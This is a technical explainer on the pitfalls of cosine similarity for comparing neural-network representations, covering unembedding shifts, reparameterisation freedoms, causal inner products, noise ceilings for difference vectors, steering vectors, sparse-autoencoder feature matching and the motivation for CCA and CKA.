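The same difficulty affects the unembeddings of a language model. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding a vector c to every unembedding adds the same number, h · c, to every logit, where h is the final activation vector after normalisation. This multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Adding c therefore changes the cosines between unembeddings without changing the model's probabilities on any input.

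Like the shared mean of activation vectors, a large c pushes all these cosines towards 1. Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, proves something stronger for any two distinct unembeddings a and b, using a shift of moderate size:

- Adding c = −(a + b)/2, which is minus their midpoint, turns them into (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, so their cosine is −1.
- Adding c = −a + (b − a)/2 turns them into (b − a)/2 and 3(b − a)/2, so their cosine is exactly 1.

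Both shifts place the origin on the line through a and b. The cosine is −1 if the origin lies between them and 1 if it lies beyond either one. For example, a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96. Adding the second shift, (−2.5, −4.5), turns them into (0.5, −0.5) and (1.5, −1.5), which have a cosine of 1.

Subtracting the mean unembedding from every unembedding fixes the origin at their mean. Weight decay also pushes the mean towards zero, because the sum of the squared norms is smallest there. In models that reuse their input embeddings as unembeddings, the shift would also change the input.

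Nielsen points out that the cosine between two unembeddings doesn't predict whether their tokens are likely together, even when the unembeddings are centred and have equal length. A final activation vector with 4,096 coordinates has norm 64 after RMSNorm. Two unembeddings with norm 1 and a cosine of 0.99 are 0.14 apart. If the activation vector points along their difference, the two tokens' logits differ by about 9, which makes one token roughly 8,500 times as likely as the other. Conversely, two tokens with perpendicular unembeddings can both receive high probability if the activation vector lies halfway between those unembeddings and no other unembedding points in a similar direction.

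The relative probability of two tokens depends on h · (a − b), where h is the hidden state and a and b are the tokens' unembeddings, so the differences between unembeddings matter more than the unembeddings themselves. Nielsen and Grivas (2026) show in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* that the cosines between all differences of unembeddings determine which rankings of labels a softmax classifier can produce, while the cosines between the unembeddings do not.

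Two models can have the same cosines between their unembeddings and still predict different labels. Suppose three labels have unembeddings (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The third label's logit is always the average of the other two, so the third label can never be the only one with the highest logit. If its unembedding is (2, 2) instead, the cosines stay the same, but the third label has the highest logit whenever both coordinates of the activation vector are positive.

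A sigmoid classifier, by contrast, decides separately whether each label applies. Adding c to every unembedding would change its decisions, so the origin is fixed. Nielsen and Grivas show that the pairwise cosines then determine which combinations of labels the model can output.

### Which changes of coordinates are possible?

One general argument covers all these cases. If the next layer computes Wh, we can replace h with Mh and W with WM⁻¹ for any invertible matrix M. This leaves the layer's output unchanged, because WM⁻¹Mh = Wh, but it may change the cosines between activation vectors. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues start from the principle that a similarity measure should not change when the model's output distribution stays the same.

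Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect in two small image classifiers by inserting such a matrix before the final layer. The average cosine changed by 0.13 in a classifier of handwritten digits and by 0.05 in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The predictions were identical, as follows from the algebra.

Each image's ten nearest neighbours changed too. The overlap between the old and new sets, measured as shared neighbours divided by all neighbours in either set, was 0.72 in both networks. Two sets of ten with that overlap share more than eight members, so Cain overstates the change in describing it as about 28% of neighbours. With a matrix that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, the single nearest neighbour changed for 37% of images.

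These experiments show what happens when someone inserts a matrix, but not whether an ordinary network of the same design could have produced the transformed vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the possible transformations depend on where in the network a researcher reads the activations.

A ReLU activation replaces negative values with zero, so ReLU(αx) = αReLU(x) for any positive α. We can therefore multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by α and divide its outgoing weights by α without changing the network's output, and α can differ between units. Suppose two inputs produce the hidden vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), which have a cosine of 0.1. Rescaling the first unit this way with α = 10 raises the cosine to 0.92.

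Smooth activation functions such as GELU don't scale in this way. But many current language models use gated MLPs, where each hidden unit is the product of a nonlinear gate and a linear term. Multiplying a unit's linear term by any nonzero factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the MLP's output unchanged, so the cosines between these hidden vectors are just as arbitrary.

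Attention allows even more changes to a model's vectors that leave its output the same. An attention head scores how relevant one token is to another by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Any invertible transformation of the queries preserves this score if the matching inverse is applied to the keys. Rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, allows fewer of these transformations, but some of them still stretch certain directions more than others, which can change the cosines between keys. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to those cosines. KeyDiff could therefore discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. They don't dispute that KeyDiff works in practice.

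The weights can compensate for far fewer transformations of the residual stream. Suppose each sublayer reads the stream through RMSNorm, with the gains folded into the next weights. The weights can still compensate for the rotation of the whole stream that Elhage and colleagues describe, because it doesn't change the norm by which RMSNorm divides. This rotation doesn't change cosines either.

Unequal stretching fails here because it changes the number that normalisation divides by, and the change differs between vectors. For example, suppose M triples the first coordinate of the stream. It lengthens (3, 4) from 5 to √97 ≈ 9.8 but leaves (0, 5) unchanged. After normalisation and multiplication by M⁻¹, the first vector is about half its proper size and the second is correct. No fixed weight matrix can correct such errors for a sufficiently varied set of activation vectors, so the only linear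 changes left are rotations, reflections and scaling by a common factor.

| Vectors compared | Changes that leave the function the same | Is the cosine preserved? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU hidden units | A positive factor for each unit | No |
| Hidden units of a gated MLP | A nonzero factor for each unit | No |
| Queries or keys without rotary encoding | Any invertible linear transformation | No |
| Residual stream before RMSNorm, gains folded into the weights | One rotation or reflection, with a common factor | Yes |
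| Softmax unembeddings | Adding one vector to all of them | No |

Multiplying one gain by 10 and dividing the corresponding column of the next weight matrix by 10 leaves the model's output unchanged. After the gain, each coordinate of the normalised vector can therefore be rescaled independently, as in the embeddings that Steck and colleagues studied. This qualifies the earlier advice to apply a sublayer's gain before taking a cosine. The result depends on how training happened to divide the scaling between the gain and the weights, so it should be reported alongside the raw cosine, not in place of it.

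The angles between vectors in a trained model are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they ask for evidence that the angles are stable across training runs before anyone draws a wider conclusion from them. A researcher can reasonably use the angles to describe one model, but they don't help explain its behaviour if they could have been different while the behaviour stayed the same.

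For the residual stream, normalisation during training achieves most of what Bouhsine wanted from it and makes the cosine well defined. But the model can still treat two vectors with a high cosine differently, because its weights can respond much more strongly to some directions than to others, as in the example with h = (6, 0, 8).

### Choosing an inner product from the model

The ordinary dot product weights every coordinate equally. A more general inner product, uᵀGv, uses a symmetric matrix G to set how much each direction counts. G must also make the inner product of every nonzero vector with itself positive. Replacing the dot product in the cosine formula with this inner product, and computing both norms from it, gives a new cosine. The proposed fix is to choose G based on how the model uses its vectors.

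*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) does this for the last layer of a language model. It describes a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for male and female. If the differences between the unembeddings in all such pairs point in the same direction, that direction represents the concept. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not.

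A causal inner product is one under which the directions of any two causally separable concepts are perpendicular. To find one without listing thousands of concepts, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary. If we learn that a randomly chosen word is French, for example, we learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix of the unembeddings:

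⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀΣ⁻¹b

In practice, this means centring the unembeddings, whitening them (rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions), and taking ordinary dot products. The inner product doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because if every unembedding changes from a to Ma, then Σ becomes MΣMᵀ, and (Ma)ᵀ(MΣMᵀ)⁻¹(Mb) = aᵀΣ⁻¹b.

For two final activation vectors u and v, the matching inner product uses Σ itself, giving uᵀΣv. This is the covariance between their logits across the vocabulary, because subtracting a vector's mean logit from each of its logits gives its dot products with the centred unembeddings. The resulting cosine is therefore the Pearson correlation between the two sets of logits.

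The correlation between the logits that two activation vectors produce can differ greatly from the vectors' cosine. Suppose the unembeddings have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the two. The activation vectors (1, 3) and (−1, 3) have a cosine of 0.8, but their logits have a correlation of −0.83.

Comparing logits is similar to one of the remedies that Steck and colleagues suggest, comparing users by their predicted scores for all items instead of by their embeddings. In language models, however, this gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, although only a few may have a realistic chance of coming next. Two inputs can therefore have highly correlated logits but different top predictions.

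### Tests of the causal inner product

Park and colleagues report that the causal inner product reflected semantic structure in experiments with LLaMA-2. A follow-up from Park's group, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to categories such as "animal" and tested it on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with categories that should not have shown the same geometry. They expected words for joy to point opposite to the direction for sadness, but the two were roughly perpendicular. Random categories, including one with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", also gave perpendicular directions, as did random, untrained unembeddings.

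Whitening explains much of this. If a model has at least as many coordinates as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular, so any invented set of categories passes the test. Similarly, in the recommender example, every item was similar only to itself. Real models have more tokens than coordinates, but random directions in thousands of dimensions are still nearly perpendicular. A causal cosine near 0 is therefore weak evidence that a model separates two concepts.

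The critique doesn't refute the causal inner product as a whole. Park and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, it converts a concept's unembedding direction into a steering direction that changes the concept's probability without affecting separable concepts. Researchers can test this prediction by steering the model, and the result doesn't depend on the geometry of random unembeddings.

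The definition also covers few concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that the original method needs concepts with two values and pairs of single tokens, and that one pair may express several concepts. Golechha and colleagues give the example of "king" and "queen", which are also playing cards. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the approach doesn't extend naturally to features like the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no obvious opposite.

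Cain proposes whitening the activation vectors themselves, which works at any layer. This also removes the dependence on coordinates, but it derives G from the spread of the data rather than the weights. In the digit classifier, the variance along different directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched some directions about 49 times as much as others. Such uneven stretching can reduce a cosine of 0.999 to roughly 0, even if the classifier doesn't use the stretched directions.

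For a hidden layer, setting G = WᵀW, where W is the next weight matrix, compares Wu with Wv. If W feeds ReLU units, this comparison still depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, because each row of W can be multiplied by a positive factor without changing the model's output, as long as the unit's bias and outgoing weights are adjusted to compensate. The scale is no longer arbitrary only when the vectors are compared by their effects on the model's output.

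### Checking by intervention

An intervention measures functional similarity, meaning how similarly the rest of the model responds to two vectors. To compare activation vectors u and v from two prompts, a researcher can run the first prompt, replace u with v at the same layer and token, and measure how much the output probabilities change. Rescaling v to the norm of u first removes the effect of their difference in length. Replacing v with u in the second prompt may give a different result, because the surrounding tokens differ.

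To judge the size of the change, one can compare it with the average effect of rotating u in random directions until its cosine with the original equals cos(u, v). If the swap changes the output much more than these rotations do, u and v differ in directions that strongly affect later layers. If it changes the output much less, they differ mostly in directions that barely affect later layers.

Even random rotations that keep the cosine very high can clearly affect a model's performance. The smaller rotations that Vardhan and Teja applied at eight layers of Pythia-410M each correspond to a cosine of about 0.998 to 0.999, but together they multiplied the model's perplexity by about 1.4.

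A small effect is harder to interpret than a large one because other tokens still carry information from the first prompt, and later layers may use it to restore what the swap removed. The difference between u and v may also matter only for a later token or a different task. Researchers should measure the effect on several later tokens and repeat the swap in varied prompts before treating the vectors as interchangeable.

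## How should cosine be used to compare prompts, checkpoints and learned directions?

A new prompt or fine-tuning often moves an activation vector by only a small fraction of its length, so the cosine between the old and new vectors stays close to 1 whichever way the vector moved. To see the direction of the change, researchers subtract what the two conditions have in common and compare what is left.

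### From raw activations to difference vectors

Suppose the activation vectors under two prompts share a component of length 10, and each prompt adds a shift of length 1 perpendicular to that component. If the shifts are at right angles to each other, the vectors are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), and their cosine is 100/101, or 0.990. If the shifts are opposite, the vectors are (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), and their cosine is 99/101, or 0.980. The cosine between the shifts is 0 in the first case and −1 in the second, but the cosine between the full activation vectors differs by only 0.01.

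A difference vector is the mean activation in one condition minus the mean activation in another, at the same layer and token position. The subtraction removes the component the two means share. Many steering vectors are difference vectors, and so is the refusal direction, which is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones.

A difference vector depends on which reference condition a researcher subtracts. In the example above, the reference was the shared component alone, and the perpendicular shifts had a cosine of 0. If the reference prompt also has its own shift of length 2 in a third direction, the difference vectors become (1, 0, −2) and (0, 1, −2), leaving out the shared coordinate. Their cosine is then 0.8, although neither of the two conditions has changed.

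Subtracting even an ordinary shared reference can raise the cosine between two difference vectors. Suppose three conditions have orthogonal means when measured from a common centre: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the third mean from the other two gives vectors with a cosine of 0.5. Sampling error can produce the same value. If all three conditions are identical and each mean comes from the same number of inputs, the error in the reference mean enters both differences, and their expected cosine is again about 0.5. The null baseline for two difference vectors that share a reference may therefore be well above 0.

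Using separate reference inputs for each difference removes the part of the cosine that comes from sampling error, but not the part that comes from a real peculiarity of the reference condition. Using a second reference condition, or a different matched reference for each difference, can show how much of the cosine depends on that peculiarity.

### How sampling noise lowers the cosine

Researchers estimate difference vectors from a limited number of inputs, and errors in the estimates lower the cosine between them. Write an estimate as δ + e, where δ is the true difference and e is a random error. The estimate's reliability R is the share of its expected squared norm that comes from δ. Independent errors don't change the expected dot product of two estimates, but they lengthen both vectors, so

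observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(R₁R₂)

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the same formula for correlations. If two estimates of the same direction each have a reliability of 0.5, their expected cosine is 0.5. In thousands of dimensions, repeating the measurement with new inputs would give nearly the same cosine each time, so a stable cosine of 0.5 is not evidence that the two true directions differ.

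The reliability of a difference vector depends on how many inputs it averages and how far apart the conditions are. With n inputs per condition and a standard deviation of σ in each of d coordinates, the difference between the two means has an expected squared error of 2dσ²/n. Let s = ‖δ‖ / (σ√d), which is the typical separation per coordinate in standard deviations. Then

R = 1 / (1 + 2 / (ns²))

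| Separation per coordinate (s) | 10 inputs per condition | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Each entry is also the cosine to expect between two independent estimates of the same direction.

In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) measured this separation in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model whose representations have 1,536 coordinates. Across six layers, harmful and harmless prompts were 0.84 to 1.56 standard deviations apart per coordinate. With 256 prompts of each kind, directions from two random halves of the data had cosines of 0.979 to 0.994, within 0.001 of the formula's prediction. This is an easy contrast, though. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so differences in style probably add to the separation.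 Subtler contrasts may need many more inputs.

### Setting a ceiling and a floor

A researcher can estimate reliability without knowing the true direction by splitting the data:

1. Split the inputs of each condition at random into two halves.
2. Compute the difference vector in each half, and take the cosine r between the two.
3. Repeat with many random splits and average the results.
4. Convert the average to the full sample size with the Spearman–Brown formula, R = 2r / (1 + r).

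The last step is necessary because the average over half the data contains twice the noise of the full average (*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, 2026). A split-half cosine of 0.5 implies a reliability of 0.67 for the full data.

The ceiling for a comparison between two difference vectors with reliabilities R₁ and R₂ is √(R₁R₂), the expected cosine if their true directions are identical. Dividing the observed cosine by this ceiling estimates the true cosine. For example, reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 give a ceiling of 0.75, so an observed cosine of 0.6 suggests a true cosine of about 0.8. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* avoids the Spearman–Brown step by also using halves of the data for the comparison itself, so that the numerator and denominator contain the same amount of noise.

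If only one of the vectors has sampling error, the correction should use only that vector's reliability. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) corrects only for the reliability of people's neural responses when comparing them with an image model, whose output for a given image is always the same. Comparing a difference vector with one of the model's own weight vectors is similar, since only the difference vector has sampling error.

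The ceiling can also rule out noise as an explanation for a low score. *The Illusion of Robustness* examines how irrelevant context changes eight models' accuracy on individual exam questions. The changes hardly correlated between models, but each model's own changes had a reliability of at least 0.75 on one benchmark. At that reliability, noise would shrink a true correlation by at most a quarter, so the models must differ in which questions the context affects.

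The correction becomes unstable when reliability is low. With an observed cosine of 0.10 and reliabilities of 0.15, it gives 0.67, but an error of 0.03 in the observed value would move the result to 0.47 or 0.87. The correction also assumes that the errors are independent. If both vectors come from the same inputs, much of the error is shared, and the observed cosine can exceed the ceiling.

Varshney's main experiment compares the refusal direction of the Qwen model with that of quantised copies, which store the weights with fewer bits. Each direction came from the same 89 harmful and 89 harmless prompts. The 8-bit copy's direction had a cosine of 0.9999 with the original, although the split-half cosine within that copy was only 0.983. The 4-bit copy's direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the original, and its split-half cosine was 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across splits.

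The 4-bit direction therefore agreed less with the original than the directions from two halves of the 4-bit data agreed with each other. Varshney concludes that quantisation rotated the direction. This conclusion is fairly safe because the comparison is biased against it. Each half contains fewer prompts, which lowers the agreement between the halves, while the 4-bit and original directions share prompts, which raises their cosine. The cosine doesn't show whether the 4-bit model still refuses when someone adds the original direction to its activations. Varshney ran that test on 45,000 responses but withheld the refusal rates because the method for detecting refusals had not been checked against human judgement.

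Varshney also criticises an earlier study that reported a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of a full-precision and a quantised Llama-2-7B, because it didn't say how many prompts it used for that figure. The two vectors are only 5 degrees apart however many prompts were used, but without that number readers can't tell whether the remaining gap is noise, or how close either vector is to the direction that more data would give. Varshney calls the split-half value a "floor", although it serves here as a ceiling, so readers should check which meaning a paper intends.

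Shuffling the condition labels gives a baseline for the cosine to expect when the conditions don't differ. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels to the inputs, recomputes both difference vectors and their cosine, and repeats this about a thousand times. When every positive example has a matching negative one, the researcher instead randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference. The shuffling must preserve any overlap in the data. If two differences share a reference sample, shuffling across all three conditions gives values around 0.5, which is the correct baseline in that case. For separate datasets, the values centre on 0, and their spread depends on the effective dimension of the activations.

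### The mean of cosines and the cosine of means

There are two ways to compare two datasets that each contain many pairs of positive and negative examples. One is to compute the difference between the representations in each pair, take cosines between individual differences from the two datasets, and average those cosines. The other is to average the differences within each dataset, then take the cosine between the two averages. The two methods can give very different results.

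Suppose both datasets have the same true direction, but a single difference has a reliability R of 0.1. The mean of the cosines is then 0.1. Averaging k differences raises the reliability to kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). With 100 pairs, the reliability and the cosine of the means are both 0.92. The mean of the cosines correctly measures how well single inputs agree, and the cosine of the means correctly measures how well the average shifts agree.

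A high cosine between means can hide subgroups. If half the inputs in each dataset move along one axis and the other half move equally far along a perpendicular axis, the means have a cosine of 1, but half of all pairs of single differences are perpendicular. A steering vector along the mean is then 45 degrees away from the direction in which each input moves. Reporting the cosines between single differences alongside the cosine between means reveals the subgroups, as long as noise isn't the reason the two values disagree.

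Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used the agreement between single differences to explain why steering works for some behaviours and fails for others. The study tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions, with each dataset covering one behaviour or personality trait. For each dataset, Braun averaged 250 differences into a steering vector and computed the cosine between each difference and that vector. The differences aligned closely with the vector in the six datasets where steering worked best, but were scattered in the six where it worked worst, with some perpendicular to the vector.

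When agreement was higher, steering also had the opposite of the intended effect on fewer inputs. The cosines could only predict these results, so Braun had to establish them by adding the vectors to the model's activations on 500 separate prompts per dataset.

The cosine between a difference vector and the mean of a set of differences is biased upwards if the set includes that vector. For pure noise, the expected cosine is about 1/√n, where n is the number of vectors in the mean. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* points this out for 61 participants compared with their own group average. With Braun's 250 differences, the bias is at most about 0.06, which is too small to matter for the contrast between the best and worst datasets.

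The overlap matters more in Braun's test of how many pairs a steering vector needs. Braun drew subsets from 500 pairs and compared each subset's vector with the vector from all 500. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.95 with 150 pairs, which Braun considers enough for a stable vector. But the 150 pairs are part of the 500, so pure noise would give a cosine of √(150/500), or about 0.55. Under the noise model above, a cosine of 0.95 in this test corresponds to only about 0.86 between vectors from two separate sets of 150 pairs. The vectors are still quite stable, but less so than a cosine of 0.95 suggests.

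### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy

A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so both have the same coordinates at first. Rotating the residual stream along with all the matrices connected to it wouldn't lower the training loss, so gradient descent is unlikely to do it. Researchers can therefore usually subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same text. This doesn't work for two models trained from different random starting points.

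The argument weakens as training changes the weights more. One check is to compute the cosine directly, then again after rotating one set of representations to best match the other. The second value is the aligned cosine similarity described in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues. The rotation should be fitted on one set of inputs and the cosines compared on another, because a rotation in thousands of dimensions easily overfits. If alignment raises the cosine a lot, the coordinates have probably drifted.

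In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used direct subtraction to find out what a model had been fine-tuned on. They studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. For each one, they ran the original and fine-tuned versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data, then averaged the difference in middle-layer activations across the texts at each of the first five tokens.

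When they added this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text similar to its fine-tuning data. They measured the similarity with cosines between text embeddings from a separate model, so these cosines describe the output, not the activations. They also gave an AI agent the steered outputs and words decoded from the differences, and asked it to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. When allowed to ask the models five questions, the agent identified the broad topic for 91% of them. An agent without this information did so for 39% with fifty questions.

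To test whether the models use these differences, Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the base model's. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data. It improved predictions on ordinary text in a Qwen and a Llama model, which suggests that the difference is partly overfitting. In Gemma3 1B it made predictions on ordinary text slightly worse, but so did similar replacements along unrelated directions. Minder and colleagues think this model's activations had moved so far from the base model's that replacing any component disrupts it. When that happens, a direct comparison with the base model is less trustworthy.

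The choice of reference model also affects comparisons between checkpoints. In the experiments, most of the fine-tuned models started from a chat model, which came from a base model. Subtracting the base model's activations therefore leaves the effects of both chat training and narrow training. The traces of the narrow training were fainter with this reference, although the agent did about equally well. The chat model is the better reference for computing a cosine between two narrowly fine-tuned models. With the base model, both differences would contain the effect of the same chat training, which would raise their cosine even if the two models had learned unrelated things.

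Results from such models may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning. Adding even a tenth as much unrelated text to the fine-tuning data greatly reduced the traces, and broad chat training left few or none.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured drift from the base model with CKNNA, a version of CKA that only counts pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. The paper compared supervised fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. Both methods reached similar accuracy on a new task. On activations from random Wikipedia paragraphs, the fine-tuned model's CKNNA similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training.

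Like CKA, CKNNA still works if fine-tuning has rotated the activations, but it can't show which direction they moved in. It also uses centred data. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every activation, as it nearly did in the narrowly trained models above, a difference vector would show the change clearly, but a centred measure would mostly miss it.

The drift scores may not explain why supervised training made the models forget more of their earlier abilities, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that activation change predicts forgetting rather poorly. In a small image network that they could retrain hundreds of times, the Euclidean distance between old and new activations explained 55% of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the new task explained 96%. They then trained the network on correct labels chosen to stay as close as possible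 to its original predictions. This supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so supervised training as such can't be the cause. Measuring drift without changing the training data could not have shown this.

### Matching the features of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or feature, has an encoder vector that determines when it is active and a decoder vector that it contributes to the sum. Researchers often interpret these features as concepts the model uses. If they are right, retraining the autoencoder from a different random initialization should find the same features. Both dictionaries describe the same model's activations, so cosine can compare their features directly, although the features come in a different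 order.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired each feature with one in the other autoencoder to maximize the average cosine. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this standard, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% in a larger autoencoder for Llama 3 8B.

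The threshold of 0.7 is far above what chance would produce, but it is a loose test of whether two features are the same. In 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 32,768 other random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15. But at a cosine of 0.7, about half of each vector's squared norm comes from the component perpendicular to the other vector, and two features that both match a third can be perpendicular to each other. The exact threshold matters less here because most pairs had cosines that were clearly high or clearly low.

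Matching features by cosine showed which directions recurred across runs, but not whether the others were meaningless. Paulo and Belrose tested that by generating a description of each feature and scoring how well it predicted where the feature was active. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, but many found only once also scored well. One of these, active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a cosine of only 0.10 with its partner in the other dictionary.

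Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment with 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors and let several features share a match. Their autoencoders were also smaller, which tends to increase overlap.

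Researchers tested whether the unstable features matter by removing features from the autoencoder's description of an activation and giving the result back to GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still harmed GPT-2's predictions much more. This test shows that individual unstable features have little effect on what the model does, which the cosines do not show.

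The unstable features still weren't random, because together they covered much the same directions in every run, even though individual features didn't match. This can happen when two dictionaries divide the same space differently. For example, the vectors (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) span the same three-dimensional space as the ordinary axes. But no vector in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any vector in the other, so a threshold of 0.7 would count all of them as unmatched.

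### When two difference vectors share a confound

Two difference vectors can have a high cosine because both datasets contain the same unintended contrast. Suppose a researcher compares a direction for deception with a direction for flattery, and in both datasets the positive prompts are longer. Each difference vector then consists of its own concept plus a shift that comes from length. If the two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and the shared shift has length k and is perpendicular to both, the cosine is

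k² / (1 + k²)

The cosine is 0.5 when the shared shift is as long as each concept's direction, and 0.8 when it is twice as long. Differences in topic, punctuation or answer format between the positive and negative examples can also raise the cosine. If every positive example ends in "Yes" and every negative one in "No", all the resulting vectors include the difference between the representations of those two words.

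Neither the split-half ceiling nor the shuffled-label floor can reveal a confound. A confound is as reproducible as a concept, so it also raises the split-half cosine. Shuffling the labels removes both the confound and the concept, so a cosine above the floor shows only that the conditions differ in some consistent way. Collecting more data doesn't help, because it also makes the estimate of the confound more precise.

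Small differences in prompt format can matter. Varshney found that the program had left out the text that some of the harmless instructions referred to, so the model received prompts such as "Summarize the given passage." with no passage. After Varshney removed the broken prompts, the distance between harmful and harmless activations fell from 40.9 to 34.3 standard deviations at one early layer and rose from 54.9 to 59.0 at a late one. Two studies that used the same faulty prompts would have shared this distortion.

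The best remedy is to balance the prompts, for example by using equal numbers of long and short prompts in both conditions, so that the effect of length cancels in each difference. If that isn't possible, the researcher can reverse the length difference in one dataset by making its positive prompts shorter than its negative ones. If the shared shift alone produced a cosine of 0.8, this changes the cosine to −0.8. The researcher can also estimate the effect of length from neutral prompts and remove that direction from both vectors, but this also removes any part of the concept that lies along it.

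Prompt format can also make two steering vectors for the same behaviour look unrelated. Braun built vectors from seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer itself. The vectors for each behaviour had clearly different directions, but they steered the model about equally well on average when tested on prompts in one standard format. They also tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. A low cosine between two steering vectors is therefore weak evidence that they affect the model differently, which can be checked by trying both on the same prompts.

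## What do CCA and CKA offer when two models do not share coordinates?

Two networks trained from different random starting points do not share coordinates, even if they have the same architecture and training data. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) do not need shared coordinates because they compare how each network arranges a whole set of inputs. The two methods differ in which aspects of that arrangement affect the similarity score.

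### Why the cosine fails between separately trained models

Cosine similarity requires layers of equal width, and even then a score between separate networks means little. Reordering a layer's hidden units along with their weights leaves the output unchanged, so a layer of 512 units has about 10^1166 equivalent orderings. In a residual stream, one can also rotate the whole space without changing the output, if the weights are adjusted to match.

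Suppose a network with two neurons gives four inputs the activation vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A second network gives the same inputs these vectors rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The two vectors for each input are then perpendicular, so the row-by-row cosine, which compares the two networks' vectors for the same input, is 0. If the second network instead has the first network's neurons in the opposite order, the four cosines are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average 0. In both cases, the next layer could recover exactly the same information by adjusting its weights.

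If the second network instead stretches the first axis tenfold, the points become (±10, ±1) and the row cosine is 11 / (√2 × √101), or 0.77, for every input. By this measure, the stretched square is fairly similar to the original and the rotated one is unrelated, although only the rotation preserves the distances between inputs.

A positive cosine between separately trained models can also be meaningless. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the activation vectors share a large mean. If each unit's value before the ReLU follows a standard normal distribution, the expected cosine between activation vectors from two unrelated networks is 1/π, or about 0.32.

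Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, give a simple example using a recurrent network, which updates a state vector at each step of a sequence. They set the weights so that each step only rotated the state. Cosine and Euclidean distance largely failed to show the similarity between early and late states, while CCA showed it.

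They also trained five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with a fixed random assignment of labels, which a network can only memorise. With a weighted form of CCA, the later layers of the networks trained on correct labels were clearly more similar to one another than those of the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained on correct labels. Cosine and Euclidean distance didn't reveal the difference between the groups.

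### How CCA works

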